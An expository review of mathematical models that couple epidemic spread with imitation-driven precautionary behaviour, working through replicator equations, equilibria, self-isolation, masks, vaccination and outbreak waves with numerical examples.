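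Liu and colleagues avoid this problem with six compartments, one for each combination of health (susceptible, infected or recovered) and behaviour. People keep their behaviour when they fall ill or recover, and they copy others regardless of health, so adding up the compartments gives a pure replicator equation for total compliance. Selection still changes how cautious people are distributed between the healthy and the sick, which a single compliance level cannot show.

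Their equations subtract a flow from protective to normal behaviour even when D is positive, which is questionable. The flow is then negative, so subtracting it adds to compliance. Summed over health states, this only doubles κ. Within a single health state, however, it can remove people from a compartment that is already empty, which could not happen if people copied only those who were better off.

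An intermediate version has five compartments. Amaral, de Oliveira and Javarone (2020), in *An epidemiological model with voluntary quarantine strategies governed by evolutionary game dynamics*, track behaviour among susceptible and infected people but ignore it among the recovered, who cannot be infected again. Susceptible and infected people copy each other, but nobody copies the recovered, so opportunities to imitate become rarer as the outbreak proceeds. This is strange, since recovered people can still set an example. With the additional compartments, the simulations do show differences between the groups, such as infections peaking earlier among people who live normally than among those in quarantine.

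### From individuals to the equation

The replicator equation tracks the share of a population using each strategy, whereas simulations can follow each person. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, proves that the two agree in a large, well-mixed population. At each step, the simulation picks one person at random to reconsider their behaviour and another as a model. If the model has the higher payoff, the first person copies them with a probability equal to the gain divided by the largest possible gain. As the population grows, chance fluctuations average out and the shares follow the replicator equation.

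Fontanari's proof holds even if people compare single outcomes instead of average payoffs, which matters for epidemics because infection is partly luck. In the running example at 10% prevalence, 5% of people who behave normally become infected in a given week and lose 100 units, while the rest lose nothing. Everyone who takes precautions loses 2 units, and the 1% of them who become infected lose another 100. If a cautious person and a normal person compare their weeks, the normal person has done better in 95% of cases, usually by just 2 units. In the other 5%, the cautious person has done better by 98 units. Averaged over all comparisons, the gains from switching to precautions are 4.85 units and those from switching away are 2.85. The difference between them is 2, which equals the payoff difference D.

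The result depends on people weighing gains in proportion to their size. If they copied whoever had the better week, regardless of the size of the difference, nearly all would drop their precautions, even though precautions have the higher average payoff. Fontanari shows more generally that the replicator equation no longer follows if the switching probability is a nonlinear function of the payoff difference, for example one that levels off for large gains.

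Learning from single outcomes is also slow. The largest possible gain in the example is 102 units, so one comparison a week gives a κ of about 0.01. At 10% prevalence, selection by infection is then twice as strong as imitation. Each person would have to make about 50 comparisons a week to reach κ = 0.5.

The replicator equation does not require people to copy only those who do better. Helbing's *Microscopic Foundation of Stochastic Game Dynamical Equations* shows that a family of rules leads to the same equation. Under one rule, people copy others at a rate that rises with the other person's payoff, regardless of their own. Under another, they switch more often the worse they are doing themselves. Adding the same constant to the switching rate in both directions leaves the equation unchanged because the added terms cancel. Compliance data that fit the replicator equation therefore can't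 show which of these rules people follow.

De Meijere and Martin compared two rules in simulations of 500 people, all connected to one another. Under the "one way" rule, people switch only to a behaviour with a higher payoff. Under the "two ways" rule, behaviour spreads like an infection, so a person may adopt one with a lower payoff but will then tend to switch back quickly. Averaged over many runs, both rules approached the replicator equation, but the "two ways" rule needed more runs for the same accuracy, and each run took longer to compute, because many of its switches cancel out. If 16 people adopt precautions and nobody drops them, the net change is 16, with a typical random error of about 4. If 116 adopt them and 100 drop them, the net change is still 16, but the error is about 15. De Meijere and Martin used the "one way" rule for the rest of their simulations.

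The replicator equation can fail in small populations or when a behaviour is rare. Helbing found that its predictions start to deviate from the true average when the variance in the number of people using a behaviour exceeds about 4% of the squared mean. If that number follows a Poisson distribution, this happens when the mean falls below about 25 people, or 5% of a simulated population of 500. Chance can also eliminate a behaviour that has only a few early adopters, even if it has a higher payoff. If chance can lead a population to either of two outcomes, the average over many simulations may not describe any single simulation.

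### What people need to see

Imitation requires people to learn what others do and what payoff they get. Helbing assumes they do this by watching others or exchanging experiences. A mask is easy to see, but someone who stays at home is mostly out of sight, and colleagues may not know whether an absent person is isolating, ill or on holiday. If people sampled others only in physical encounters, they would meet cautious people less often than x implies, and precautions would spread more slowly. Poletti and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that imitation depends on information rather than physical contact. *Analysis of a Competitive Bivirus SIS Epidemic Model* similarly assumes that the interactions through which people imitate do not spread the disease.

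Payoffs are harder to observe than behaviour. The burden of isolating is visible, but nobody can observe the infection they avoided. Most of the models avoid this problem by calculating payoffs from prevalence, as if people learned of the danger from the news and looked to others only for examples of how to respond. But someone who can work out from the news that precautions are worthwhile hardly needs to meet a person who already takes them. The equation depends on such meetings, and without them the characteristic lag would disappear.

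There is some evidence that people wait for examples. Bauch and Bhattacharyya point out that vaccine coverage in England and Wales took four to five years to reach its lowest point after both the whooping cough scare of the 1970s and the MMR scare of the 1990s, although newspapers and television reported the alleged risks intensively from the start. They suggest that refusal had to spread from parent to parent. But a gradual rise in fear could have caused the same delay without imitation.

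## Where infection and compliance settle in the long run

Coupling the replicator equation for compliance with an epidemic model captures how compliance and prevalence affect each other. They may reach a rest point, where both stop changing. If a disease leaves no lasting immunity, the stable rest points describe how many people are infected and how many still take precautions after the first waves.

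### Finding the rest points and testing them

The SIS model of Satapathi and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. The constant payoffs of infected people lead all of them to take precautions eventually. Two variables then remain, prevalence I and compliance x among susceptible people:

dI/dt = [β(1 − (1 − α)x)(1 − I) − γ]·I

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(1 − α)βL·I − k]

Here β is the transmission rate from infected people who take precautions, α is the factor by which precautions multiply a susceptible person's risk, L is the loss from an infection, and k is the loss from taking precautions. The second bracket is the payoff difference, and the imitation rate is 1.

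A rest point is a state in which neither prevalence nor compliance changes. Prevalence is constant if there is no disease or if each case infects exactly one other person. Compliance is constant if nobody complies, if everybody complies, or if the payoff difference is zero. These conditions allow five rest points: two without disease, where compliance is zero or complete, and three with endemic disease, where compliance is zero, partial or complete.

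Not every disease has all of these equilibria. With β = 0.15, γ = 0.1, α = 0.5, L = 80 and k = 1, a case in a fully susceptible population infects 1.5 people if no susceptible person takes precautions, but only 0.75 if all of them do. The disease therefore cannot persist under full compliance. Without compliance, prevalence would settle at one third of the population. Partial compliance is an equilibrium only if complying and not complying have equal payoffs, which happens at a prevalence of 1/6. Prevalence stays at that level if 40% of susceptible people comply.

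A rest point is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. At the endemic point without compliance, the payoff difference is 6 × 1/3 − 1 = +1, so if a few people start to take precautions, their number grows at a rate of 1 per unit of time and the population moves away from that point. Liu and colleagues call the corresponding condition in their model the "invasion boundary" because it determines when precautions can spread from a few people.

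The general tool for such tests is the Jacobian, a table that lists how each rate of change responds to a small increase in each variable. Its eigenvalues are the growth rates of small disturbances. If all of them have negative real parts, disturbances die out and the rest point is stable. At the partial-compliance equilibrium the Jacobian is:

| Effect on | of higher prevalence | of higher compliance |
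|---|---|---|
| the rate of change of prevalence | −0.02 | −0.0104 |
| the rate of change of compliance | +1.44 | 0 |

Higher prevalence leaves fewer people to infect, which pushes prevalence back down, and it also makes more people comply, which reduces infections. With two variables, an equilibrium is stable if the diagonal entries of the Jacobian matrix have a negative sum (here −0.02) and its determinant is positive (here 0 × −0.02 + 0.0104 × 1.44 = 0.015). Satapathi and colleagues show that both conditions hold whenever this equilibrium exists, so it is always stable, although the population may approach it in shrinking oscillations.

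Exactly one rest point is stable for any set of parameters, apart from borderline cases. With the values above, the disease dies out if an infection lasts less than 6.7 units of time. Between 6.7 and 8 units, the disease persists but no healthy people take precautions. Between 8 and 16 units some do, and above 16 all do. At each boundary, two rest points meet and swap stability (a transcritical bifurcation).

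The Jacobian describes only how the system responds to small disturbances. For the regimes without partial compliance, Satapathi and colleagues use a topological argument to rule out cycles once all infected people take precautions, so populations approach the stable point from almost any starting state. Their argument does not cover partial compliance, but the Bendixson–Dulac criterion, a standard test for closed loops, rules out cycles there too. Dividing both equations by I·x(1 − x) gives a system whose divergence is negative everywhere, so it cannot cycle.

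### Why prevalence settles at the threshold

At a partial-compliance equilibrium, x lies between 0 and 1, so the factor x(1 − x) is not zero. Compliance can therefore be constant only if the payoff difference is zero, which requires prevalence to be at the threshold. This means the replicator equation determines prevalence. The epidemic equation, which would determine prevalence in a model without behaviour, instead determines how many people must comply to keep it at the threshold.

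Compliance rises when prevalence is above the threshold and falls when prevalence is below it. If the disease becomes more transmissible, prevalence increases at first, but this leads more people to comply until the added compliance fully offsets the greater transmissibility and prevalence returns to the threshold.

Satapathi and colleagues also examine the case where behaviour changes much faster than infection. Everybody then takes precautions when prevalence is above the threshold and nobody does when it is below, and prevalence again converges to the threshold. They point out that the same equation describes a government that imposes distancing whenever prevalence exceeds a set level.

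But the threshold may depend on the transmission rate. In their model it is k/((1 − α)βL), which falls as β rises because people weigh their risk of infection, and a given number of cases is more dangerous if the disease spreads more easily. If β rises from 0.15 to 0.2 in the example, compliance among susceptible people rises from 40% to 86%, which more than offsets the faster transmission, and prevalence falls from 16.7% to 12.5%. Prevalence is independent of transmissibility only if people respond to prevalence itself, or if some other feature of the model cancels the effect.

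### The self-isolation model

In de Meijere and Martin's model, people respond directly to prevalence and incidence. The model divides infected people into four groups. Newly infected people are undecided, meaning that they are infectious but do not yet know they are ill or have not yet arranged to stay at home. A share x of them then isolates and infects nobody, while the rest carry on as before. Some of those who isolate stop before they recover and join a "fatigued" group, which is less infectious than the undecided group because its members either remain careful or carry less virus.

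Let U, Q and F be the shares of the population that are undecided, isolating and fatigued, and I the total prevalence, which also includes those who refuse to isolate. With the average length of an infection as the unit of time, the equations are

dI/dt = R0(1 − I)(I − Q − εF) − I

dU/dt = R0(1 − I)(I − Q − εF) − (1 + u)U

dQ/dt = uxU − (1 + q)Q

dF/dt = qQ − F

dx/dt = κx(1 − x)[pI + (1 − p)·incidence − c/(1 + q)].

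The first term in the first two equations is incidence. The parameter u is the rate at which people decide, q is the rate at which they abandon isolation, and ε is the reduction in infectiousness afterwards. The parameter p is the weight people give to prevalence relative to incidence. Isolation lasts 1/(1 + q) on average and costs c per unit of time, so its average total cost is c/(1 + q).

Suppose that u = 3, q = 1 and ε = 0.5. Someone willing to isolate is undecided for a quarter of the infection on average, isolated for three eighths of it, and out again at half the usual infectiousness for the remaining three eighths. Such a person infects 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.375 = 0.4375 times as many people as someone who refuses. If everyone were willing to isolate, the reproduction number would therefore drop from R0 to R1 = 0.4375·R0. The general formula is

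R1 = R0[1 − (u/(1 + u))·((1 + εq)/(1 + q))].

De Meijere and Martin find five equilibria, in the same pattern as before:

| Equilibrium | Compliance | Prevalence | Stable if |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disease, no compliance | 0 | 0 | R0 ≤ 1 |
| No disease, full compliance | 1 | 0 | never |
| Endemic, no compliance | 0 | 1 − 1/R0 | R0 > 1 and 1 − 1/R0 < c/(1 + q) |
| Endemic, partial compliance | between 0 and 1 | c/(1 + q) | it exists and κ is small enough |
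| Endemic, full compliance | 1 | 1 − 1/R1 | 1 − 1/R1 > c/(1 + q) |

Which of the last three occurs depends on how prevalence compares with the total cost of isolating. People have no reason to start isolating if prevalence stays below that cost even when nobody isolates, and no reason to stop if it stays above the cost even when everyone does. Otherwise, some people isolate and others do not, and prevalence equals the cost.

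With five variables, checking that all the eigenvalues have negative real parts requires a set of inequalities called the Routh–Hurwitz criterion. For partial compliance, de Meijere and Martin could prove that the inequalities hold only if people imitate one another slowly enough. In a simulation with κ 5% above the critical value, compliance kept oscillating. In their model, people decide once per infection, so a change of opinion affects transmission only after a delay.

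Now let c = 0.4. The total cost of isolating is 0.4/2 = 0.2, so the threshold prevalence is 20%. The compliance needed to hold prevalence there is

x = (1/0.5625)·(1 − 1/(0.8·R0)),

where 0.5625 is the share of transmission that a person prevents by being willing to isolate, and 0.8 is the share of the population that is susceptible. The outcomes for different diseases are:

| R0 | Compliance | Prevalence | Prevalence if nobody ever isolated |
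|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 20% | 33% |
| 2 | 67% | 20% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 89% | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 100% | 24% | 67% |
| 4 | 100% | 43% | 75% |

Nobody isolates until R0 exceeds 1.25. As R0 increases from there to about 2.86, compliance rises from zero to 100% and prevalence stays at 20%. Beyond 2.86, compliance cannot increase any further, so prevalence rises again.

For R0 = 2, 20% of the population is infected, with 5% each undecided, isolating, refusing and fatigued. If everyone were willing to isolate, R1 would be 0.875 and the disease would die out. But universal willingness cannot last if people choose for themselves, because refusing has the higher payoff as soon as prevalence drops below 20%. Imitation therefore helps a population that starts with little compliance and harms one that starts with a lot. If 90% of people always isolated out of habit, they would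 eliminate this disease, whereas people who keep reconsidering end up with 67% compliance and an endemic infection.

The formula for long-run prevalence, c/(1 + q), contains neither u nor ε. If people who leave isolation early became so careful that they infected nobody (ε = 1), compliance at R0 = 2 would fall from 67% to 50% and prevalence would remain 20%. Faster testing, which raises u, also lowers compliance without changing prevalence. De Meijere and Martin see this as a benefit, since fewer people have to isolate for the same level of infection. But while compliance is partial, neither measure reduces infections in the long run, however strong it is. Lower costs do reduce them. If paid sick leave halved c, prevalence would halve to 10% and compliance would rise from 67% to 79%.

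### The longest isolation that everyone accepts

A longer isolation period prevents more infections per person but is a greater burden, so fewer people accept it. Suppose that an infection lasts ten days on average, R0 is 2.5 and the other parameters are as above. If isolation lasts until recovery, an average of ten days, only 44% of people comply and prevalence is 40%. If it lasts eight days on average, compliance is 61% and prevalence is 32%. If it lasts five days on average, compliance is 89% and prevalence is 20%.

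Prevalence is lowest, at 16%, when isolation lasts just under four days, the longest period for which everyone complies. Shortening isolation further cannot increase compliance and only releases infectious people earlier, so prevalence rises again, reaching 27% at an average of two days.

There is no such intermediate optimum if isolation is cheap enough. When people isolate until they recover, they infect others only while undecided, so R1 is R0/(1 + u). Everyone accepts even this longest isolation if

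c < 1 − (1 + u)/R0,

and shortening it then brings no gain in compliance. For u = 3 and R0 = 5, the limit is a cost of 0.2.

The best isolation period depends on what people do after they leave isolation. In the model, the fatigued group's caution reduces transmission but carries no payoff penalty, which favours short isolation. If people took no care afterwards (ε = 0), the best average period in the example would be 6.2 days instead of four, and prevalence would be 25% instead of 16%. At R0 = 1.5 and ε = 0.5, the formulas imply that prevalence falls towards zero as the isolation period approaches zero, since enough people would be cautious without isolating. The trade-off between duration and compliance is plausible, but the exact number of days is not a basis for policy.

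### Following new cases or current cases

The weight p also has no effect on the equilibria, because incidence equals prevalence when infection levels are steady and time is measured in units of the average infection length. If infections last ten days, daily new cases are only a tenth of prevalence, so people who reacted to the daily count as strongly as others react to prevalence would tolerate ten times as many infections. The result therefore assumes that people who follow new cases adjust for this difference in scale.

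Before the equilibrium, the weight people give to incidence does matter, because incidence is a stronger signal while an outbreak grows. In de Meijere and Martin's simulations, giving incidence more weight either lowered the first peak or left it unchanged, and had little effect on average prevalence over the whole period. The peak fell most when R0 was high and people changed their minds quickly, but the reduction was small in most cases.

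They repeated the simulations on data from more than 700 students at a university in Copenhagen. The simulated disease spread between students whose phones had been close enough to connect by Bluetooth, and simulated opinions spread between Facebook friends. The advantage of incidence persisted, and the equilibria were fairly close to the predictions, although oscillations sometimes died out faster. This tests whether the results hold for a realistic pattern of contacts, but not whether real people decide as the model assumes, because both the disease and the opinions were simulated.

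### Temporary immunity and vaccination

Saad-Roy and Traulsen (2023), in *Dynamics in a behavioral–epidemiological model for individual adherence to a nonpharmaceutical intervention*, found the same compensation for a disease that leaves temporary immunity. They use an SIRS model, in which recovered people eventually become susceptible again. The precaution, such as a mask, multiplies transmission by p if either person in a contact uses it, and by p² if both do. The risk that people weigh is therefore

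risk = βI(1 − (1 − p)x),

which takes into account how many of their contacts comply. If ξ is the perceived harm from an infection and c the cost of the precaution, the payoff difference is (1 − p)ξ × risk − c. Under partial compliance it is zero, so

risk = c/((1 − p)ξ).

Costs here determine each susceptible person's risk of infection, which in turn determines prevalence. With c = 1 per week, ξ = 10 and p = 0.5, susceptible people become infected at a rate of 0.2 per week, so they spend an average of five weeks susceptible, then one week infected and 13 weeks immune. Prevalence is therefore one week in 19, or 5.3%, ignoring births and deaths, which have little effect here. The transmission rate β does not affect prevalence, only compliance, which is 48% at β = 5 per week and 91% at β = 7.

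The model has the same five kinds of equilibrium as the self-isolation model, but here Saad-Roy and Traulsen could prove that whenever partial compliance exists, it is stable against small disturbances. People can put on or take off a mask at any time, so their behaviour affects transmission immediately. Each additional person who complies also lowers the risk for everyone else, which weakens the incentive to comply and stabilises the equilibrium further.

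They warn that if a government introduces another measure that cuts β from 7 to 5, compliance with the voluntary precaution falls from 91% to 48% and prevalence stays at 5.3%. They suggest making the voluntary precaution cheaper or easier at the same time. In the Max Planck Society's *Individual decision-making in a pandemic* (2023), Traulsen applies the same reasoning to the virus, whose evolution can raise the transmission rate without raising infections.

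However, prevalence in this example would be low even without precautions. Since 13 weeks of immunity follow each week of illness, prevalence could never exceed one in 14, or 7.1%. At β = 5, it would be 5.7% if nobody took precautions, and 48% compliance reduces it by less than half a percentage point. Compensation therefore prevents much smaller changes here than in the SIS model, where prevalence would range from 20% to 65% without it.

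Longer immunity can remove the incentive to comply. If immunity lasted a year on average, a susceptible person's risk of infection at β = 5 would be about 0.075 per week, even with nobody taking precautions. This is below the 0.2 at which precautions become worthwhile, so nobody would take them.

Fewer people can also end up taking a precaution when it is more effective. If masks blocked 80% of transmission instead of half, compliance at β = 7 would fall from 91% to 76%, but prevalence would also fall, from 5.3% to 4.5%. Because the mask gives more protection for the same burden, people are willing to wear it at a lower risk of infection, and fewer of them have to wear one to keep the risk that low.

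Vaccination reduces infections even under partial compliance. If 5% of susceptible people receive a vaccine each week, and its protection fades as fast as immunity from infection, prevalence falls from 5.3% to 4.5%. The risk to a susceptible person is still 0.2 per week, but fewer people are susceptible. Compliance at β = 5 drops from 48% to 22%, which offsets part of the benefit.

This result depends on people responding to their own risk of infection. If they responded to prevalence instead, as in the self-isolation model, equilibrium prevalence would stay at the threshold regardless of vaccination, as long as compliance remained partial. The model also gives vaccinated and unvaccinated people the same payoffs, although those who feel protected would probably drop their precautions first. Evidence on whether people respond to case numbers or to their own risk would therefore help predict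 the effect of a vaccination campaign.

### When compliers catch the disease less often

Saad-Roy and Traulsen use a single prevalence for everyone, as if people who comply were infected as often as those who do not. Liu and colleagues track the two groups separately, and in their model total infections do depend on the transmission rate.

The payoff condition still determines the risk to people who behave normally. With Liu and colleagues' values (c = 1 and ξ = 5) and a precaution that halves transmission, this risk is 0.4 per week, and the risk to those who comply is 0.2. When only some people comply, 6.1% of non-compliers and 5.3% of compliers are infected at equilibrium, whatever the transmission rate β. But more people comply when β is higher. Solving the equations shows that overall prevalence falls from 6.1% to 5.3% as β rises from 6.6 to 15.2 per week, so a more transmissible disease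 again infects slightly fewer people. Outside this range, either nobody or everybody complies, and prevalence rises with β as usual.

Separating the groups also shows that simple case counts can mislead. At β = 10, about 60% of people comply, and they account for 57% of infections even though each of them is less likely to be infected than a non-complier. So if a survey found that most patients wore masks, that would not show that masks fail.

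### Two viruses

Catalano and colleagues extend the SIS model to two viruses that cannot infect the same person at once. If only virus i survives and some people keep their distance, its prevalence is c/(2r_i), where c is the cost of distancing and r_i is the perceived danger of the virus. Prevalence again does not depend on the transmission rate. If a new virus that seems half as dangerous displaces the old one, prevalence doubles.

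Two viruses can persist together only if their reproduction numbers are exactly equal. Distancing reduces contacts for both by the same factor, so when one virus holds steady, one with a higher reproduction number still grows. If the numbers are equal, there is a line of equilibria, and the starting point determines the mix of the two viruses. With partial distancing, the total perceived danger is the same everywhere on that line, so where the prevalence of the more feared virus is one percentage point lower, the prevalence of the other is more than one point higher.

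*Analysis of a Competitive Bivirus SIS Epidemic Model* extends several of the stability results to almost all starting points, but the result for partial distancing still covers only small disturbances. Since no two real viruses have exactly equal reproduction numbers, the model predicts that one will always displace the other. The paper's examples, influenza and the common cold, have long circulated together, so its assumption that each infection blocks the other and leaves no immunity is probably too strict for them.

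### What compensation depends on

Full compensation requires a single prevalence at which the two behaviours have equal payoffs. Payoffs that are linear in prevalence guarantee this. If perceived risk levels off as prevalence rises, or if social pressure makes a behaviour more attractive as it becomes common, there may be several such prevalences and more than one stable outcome.

The long-run outcome also depends on how people take up precautions. In *How complex behavioural contagion can prevent infectious diseases from becoming endemic* (2026), the rate at which people adopt a behaviour depends nonlinearly on how many of their contacts already practise it. The behaviour can then persist without any disease. In some cases a moderate R0 leads to an endemic infection, while a higher R0 leads so many people to take precautions that the disease disappears. This cannot happen under payoff-based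 imitation, because precautions always decline when there is no risk of infection.

Complete compensation also depends on everyone facing the same costs. Suppose that half the population in the self-isolation example has a threshold of 20% and the other half a threshold of 40%, and that people copy only others in their own half. At R0 = 1.6, some of the low-threshold half isolates and prevalence is 20%. At R0 = 2, all of the low-threshold half isolates but none of the high-threshold half does, and prevalence is 30%. At R0 = 2.5, some of the high-threshold half also isolates and prevalence is 40%. Compensation is complete only while some people in one half isolate and others in the same half do not. If costs varied gradually across the population, prevalence would rise steadily with R0, although more slowly than without any response.

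People must also know how much infection there is, and De Meijere and Martin assume that everyone has exact, up-to-date figures. If testing found only half of all cases and people took the figures at face value, their behaviour would hold reported prevalence at 20% while true prevalence was 40%. At R0 = 2, compliance would be 30% instead of 67%. Better testing could therefore reduce infections even if no patient isolated sooner as a result. A delay in the figures would not change the equilibrium, because prevalence is constant there, but it could prevent the population from settling at it.

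Finally, the disease must be endemic, because infections can continue at the threshold indefinitely only if the susceptible group is replenished. In an SIR outbreak, behaviour may hold prevalence near the threshold for a while, but infections eventually fall to zero, and compliance then does too.

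## One outbreak: lower peaks, long tails and second waves

An outbreak that leaves lasting immunity always ends in the same state, but behaviour can change how high prevalence climbs, when it peaks and whether it rises again. Behaviour can also change the final size, which is the share of the population that catches the disease at some point.

### A baseline outbreak

Poletti and colleagues simulate an outbreak with the transmissibility of the 2009 swine flu, where R0 is 1.4 and an infection lasts 2.8 days. Precautions cut a person's risk of infection by 15% and become worthwhile when prevalence exceeds 1%. At the start, 0.1% of the population is infected and one susceptible person in a million takes precautions. Compliance x among susceptible people follows

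dx/dt = x(1 − x)[0.15βI + ρ(I/0.01 − 1)S], with ρ = 10 per day.

The first term in the brackets is selection by infection, which is negligible here. The second is imitation, which depends on the payoff difference I/0.01 − 1, measured in units of the cost of precautions. This difference is −1 without disease, zero at the threshold of 1% prevalence and +1 at 2%.

Prevalence passes 1% after about 17 days. Almost everyone carries on as normal for about four more days, then nearly the whole population adopts precautions within a day. Each case now infects 1.12 others instead of 1.31, so infections keep rising, but slowly. Solving the equations gives a peak prevalence of about 2.2% on day 34. If nobody had reacted, prevalence would have peaked three days later and about twice as high.

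Prevalence declines slowly. It is back at 1% around day 58, when 70% of the population is still susceptible. Each case then infects 0.84 others on average if everyone is careful and 0.99 if nobody is. As people drop their precautions, the decline almost stalls, which produces a long tail of infections. Roughly 40% of the population eventually catches the disease, compared with 51% if nobody reacts.

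The equation gives the published four-day delay only if compliance cannot fall below its starting value of one in a million, which the figures above assume. Without this floor, compliance would shrink to practically nothing during the first 17 days, when precautions aren't worth taking. People would then need almost 12 days after the crossing to respond, and prevalence would by then be about 3.5%.

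### When nobody reacts

A population with a high threshold may never respond at all. To find the limit, divide the SIR equation for I by the one for S, which gives

dI/dS = −1 + 1/(R0·S).

Integrating from the start of the outbreak, when S is 1 and I is close to zero, gives

I = 1 − S + ln(S)/R0.

Prevalence peaks when each case infects exactly one other person, at S = 1/R0. The peak of an outbreak without any reaction is therefore

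1 − 1/R0 − ln(R0)/R0.

For R0 = 1.4 this is 1 − 0.714 − 0.240, or about 4.5%. If the threshold is higher, precautions are never worth taking and the outbreak follows the plain SIR model. The limit rises to 15% for R0 = 2 and 30% for R0 = 3, so a more contagious disease may reach a threshold that a mild flu never does.

Even when the threshold is below the peak, people may not respond, because prevalence also has to stay above the threshold for long enough. In the baseline, if people imitated one another about 25 times more slowly, half of them would not be taking precautions until around when the outbreak peaked anyway.

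Between these extremes, a lower threshold and faster imitation both reduce the peak and the final size. A lower threshold can also delay the peak. With a threshold of 0.4% instead of 1%, people respond about a week earlier, but their 15% cut in risk only slows the growth, so the peak is lower, at 1.7%, and comes a week later, around day 41. When Poletti and colleagues kept people unaware of the disease for longer, the peak and the final size both grew, and a sufficiently late alert made no noticeable difference. Poletti, Ajelli and Merler (2012), in *Risk perception and effectiveness of uncoordinated behavioral responses in an emerging epidemic*, likewise found that earlier warnings allow larger reductions.

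### Why stronger protection stops helping

In the simulations, cutting risky contacts by 25% led to the same final size and peak date as total isolation.

The peak is easier to explain. When people respond, about 94% of the population is still susceptible. The table shows what happens next at different levels of protection, again with the baseline values.

| Cut in risk | People each case infects after the response | Susceptible share when prevalence is back at 1% | People each case would infect if everyone then relaxed |
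|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.12 | 70% | 0.99 |
| 25% | 0.99 | 84% | 1.18 |
| 40% | 0.79 | 91% | 1.28 |
| 100% | 0 | 94% | 1.31 |

A 25% cut is just enough to stop the growth as soon as people respond, so prevalence peaks at that moment. A larger cut cannot make the peak earlier or lower, because nobody takes precautions before then.

The final size depends on what happens after the peak. With stronger protection, prevalence falls faster, but people also relax sooner, while more of them are still susceptible. Infections then rise again. This continues until the share of the population that has been infected reaches the herd immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R0 or 29% here, at which immunity alone prevents growth. If behaviour held prevalence at exactly 1%, reaching this threshold would take about ten weeks. People would then have no reason to resume their precautions, and the remaining infections would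 spread to another 11% of the population before dying out. The total is about 40%, however effective the precautions are, and the baseline outbreak is already close to that.

The last column of the table also explains the second waves. After a 15% cut, enough people are immune when precautions end to keep prevalence falling. After a 40% cut, each case then infects 1.28 people, so a second wave follows. *Behavioural response to heterogeneous severity of COVID-19 explains temporal variation of cases* describes the same pattern in another model, in which precautions alternately strengthen and weaken and the number of people each case infects oscillates around one. This can happen without new susceptible people because the first wave left most of the population uninfected.

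Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *The Complex Interplay Between Risk Tolerance and the Spread of Infectious Diseases*, found a similar limit in a model without imitation. Susceptible people adopt precautions at a rate proportional to prevalence and drop them at a constant rate. Once precautions are effective enough, or enough people adopt them quickly, the final size equals the herd immunity threshold exactly, and further protection does not reduce it. The last 11% in the example above disappears because people in this model respond a little at any prevalence, so caution fades as infections decline. Lowering the threshold in the imitation model has nearly the same effect. If behaviour held prevalence at 0.1% instead of 1%, the final size would be about 32%.

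Effective precautions can be worthwhile despite this limit. Nguyen and colleagues point out that for many parameter values the limit is never reached, and stronger protection always helps. A lower, later peak also leaves hospitals with fewer patients at once. The limit applies only if people go on relaxing until the outbreak is over. If a vaccine arrives first, the infections that precautions have postponed may never happen.

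Nguyen and colleagues found that, in a small range of parameters, the final size rose slightly as the share of risk-averse people increased. Poletti, Caprile and colleagues proved in their 2009 paper on spontaneous behavioural changes that adding imitation to an SIR model reduces the final size. The two results are consistent because the 2009 paper compares imitation with no response at all, whereas Nguyen and colleagues compare a stronger response with a weaker one.

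### Behaviour much faster than infection

The outbreak is easier to analyse if behaviour changes much faster than infection levels do. Compliance is then almost always close to 0% or 100%, and the outbreak alternates between two ordinary SIR models, one with normal transmission and one with reduced transmission. The remaining task is to work out when it switches.

In the fast limit that Satapathi and colleagues use, everyone switches exactly at the threshold. Schecter instead calculates the delay that imitation causes. Since the odds of compliance depend on the accumulated payoff difference, people switch when the total accumulated since the previous switch returns to zero. If precautions have been the worse choice by one unit for ten days, they have to be the better choice by one unit for another ten days before people adopt them. Faster imitation multiplies both sides of this balance by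 the same factor, so it doesn't change the date of the switch. The entry–exit function gives this date.

Schecter calculated three outbreaks with a threshold of 10%, where R0 is 3 under normal behaviour and 0.6 when everyone takes precautions. They differ only in how many people are infected at the start:

| Infected at the start | Prevalence when people adopt precautions | Prevalence when people drop them | Never infected |
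|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20.6% | 3.7% | 14.0% |
| 4% | 18.4%, then 12.2% | 4.5%, then 8.1% | 14.6% |
| 7% | 13.5%, 13.2%, then 12.6% | 7.1%, 7.3%, then 7.8% | 13.9% |

The outbreak that starts with the fewest cases has the highest first peak, because precautions have been the worse choice for longer. The number of switches varies from two to six, but the share of people who escape infection hardly changes. Without any response, about 6% of people would escape infection.

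The rule becomes implausible for outbreaks that start from very few cases. With Schecter's values, if one person in a million is initially infected, the quiet period is so long that the accumulated payoff difference never returns to zero. Nobody would take precautions, even though prevalence would reach 30%, three times the threshold. Real people would surely react, partly because some are always cautious. A small minority of such people shortens the delay considerably, as the four-day response in the baseline shows.

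Schecter proved that the full model approaches this sequence of switches as behaviour changes faster, provided the sequence is finite. It is not known whether the sequence is always finite. The analysis also assumes that precautions are strong enough to push the reproduction number below one, which they are not in the baseline of Poletti and colleagues.

### Voluntary quarantine

Amaral and colleagues obtained recurrent waves in a model where people choose between normal life and quarantine. Quarantine has a constant payoff of −Ω, as if it removed all risk of infection. Normal life has a payoff of −δβ_N·I, where β_N is the transmission rate between people who live normally and δ is the perceived harm of the disease. The threshold prevalence is therefore

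Ω/(δβ_N).

With Ω = 1 and β_N = 5, it is 4% for δ = 5 and 2% for δ = 10. People mostly copy those with higher payoffs but occasionally make mistakes. Half of the population starts in quarantine, so there are always enough examples to copy and the long initial delay does not occur.

The epidemic has a single large peak when people perceive no harm (δ = 0), two smaller waves when δ = 5, three when δ = 10 and five when δ = 16. A surge of people leaving quarantine precedes every new wave, and when δ is high, the first wave is not always the largest. If official figures include only half of all cases, a population with δ = 10 behaves as if δ were 5, so it has fewer, higher waves.

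Perceived harm greatly reduces the highest prevalence but has only a small effect on the final size. The herd immunity threshold probably explains much of the difference. If β_N = 5 and infections last one unit of time on average, the outbreak cannot end for good until 80% of the population is immune, because people eventually leave quarantine. In an SIR model without any response, 99% would be infected, so even an ideal response could spare only about a fifth of the population. With β_N = 1.5, these figures are 33% and 58%, so an ideal response could prevent a larger share of infections. This agrees with the simulations, where the final size fell most clearly when β_N was below 2.

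The final size also goes up and down as δ increases, instead of falling steadily. This is likely because a small change in δ can shift the timing of the waves. If the population reaches the herd immunity threshold between two waves, few infections follow, but if it does so in the middle of a wave, many people are still infectious and total infections overshoot the threshold.

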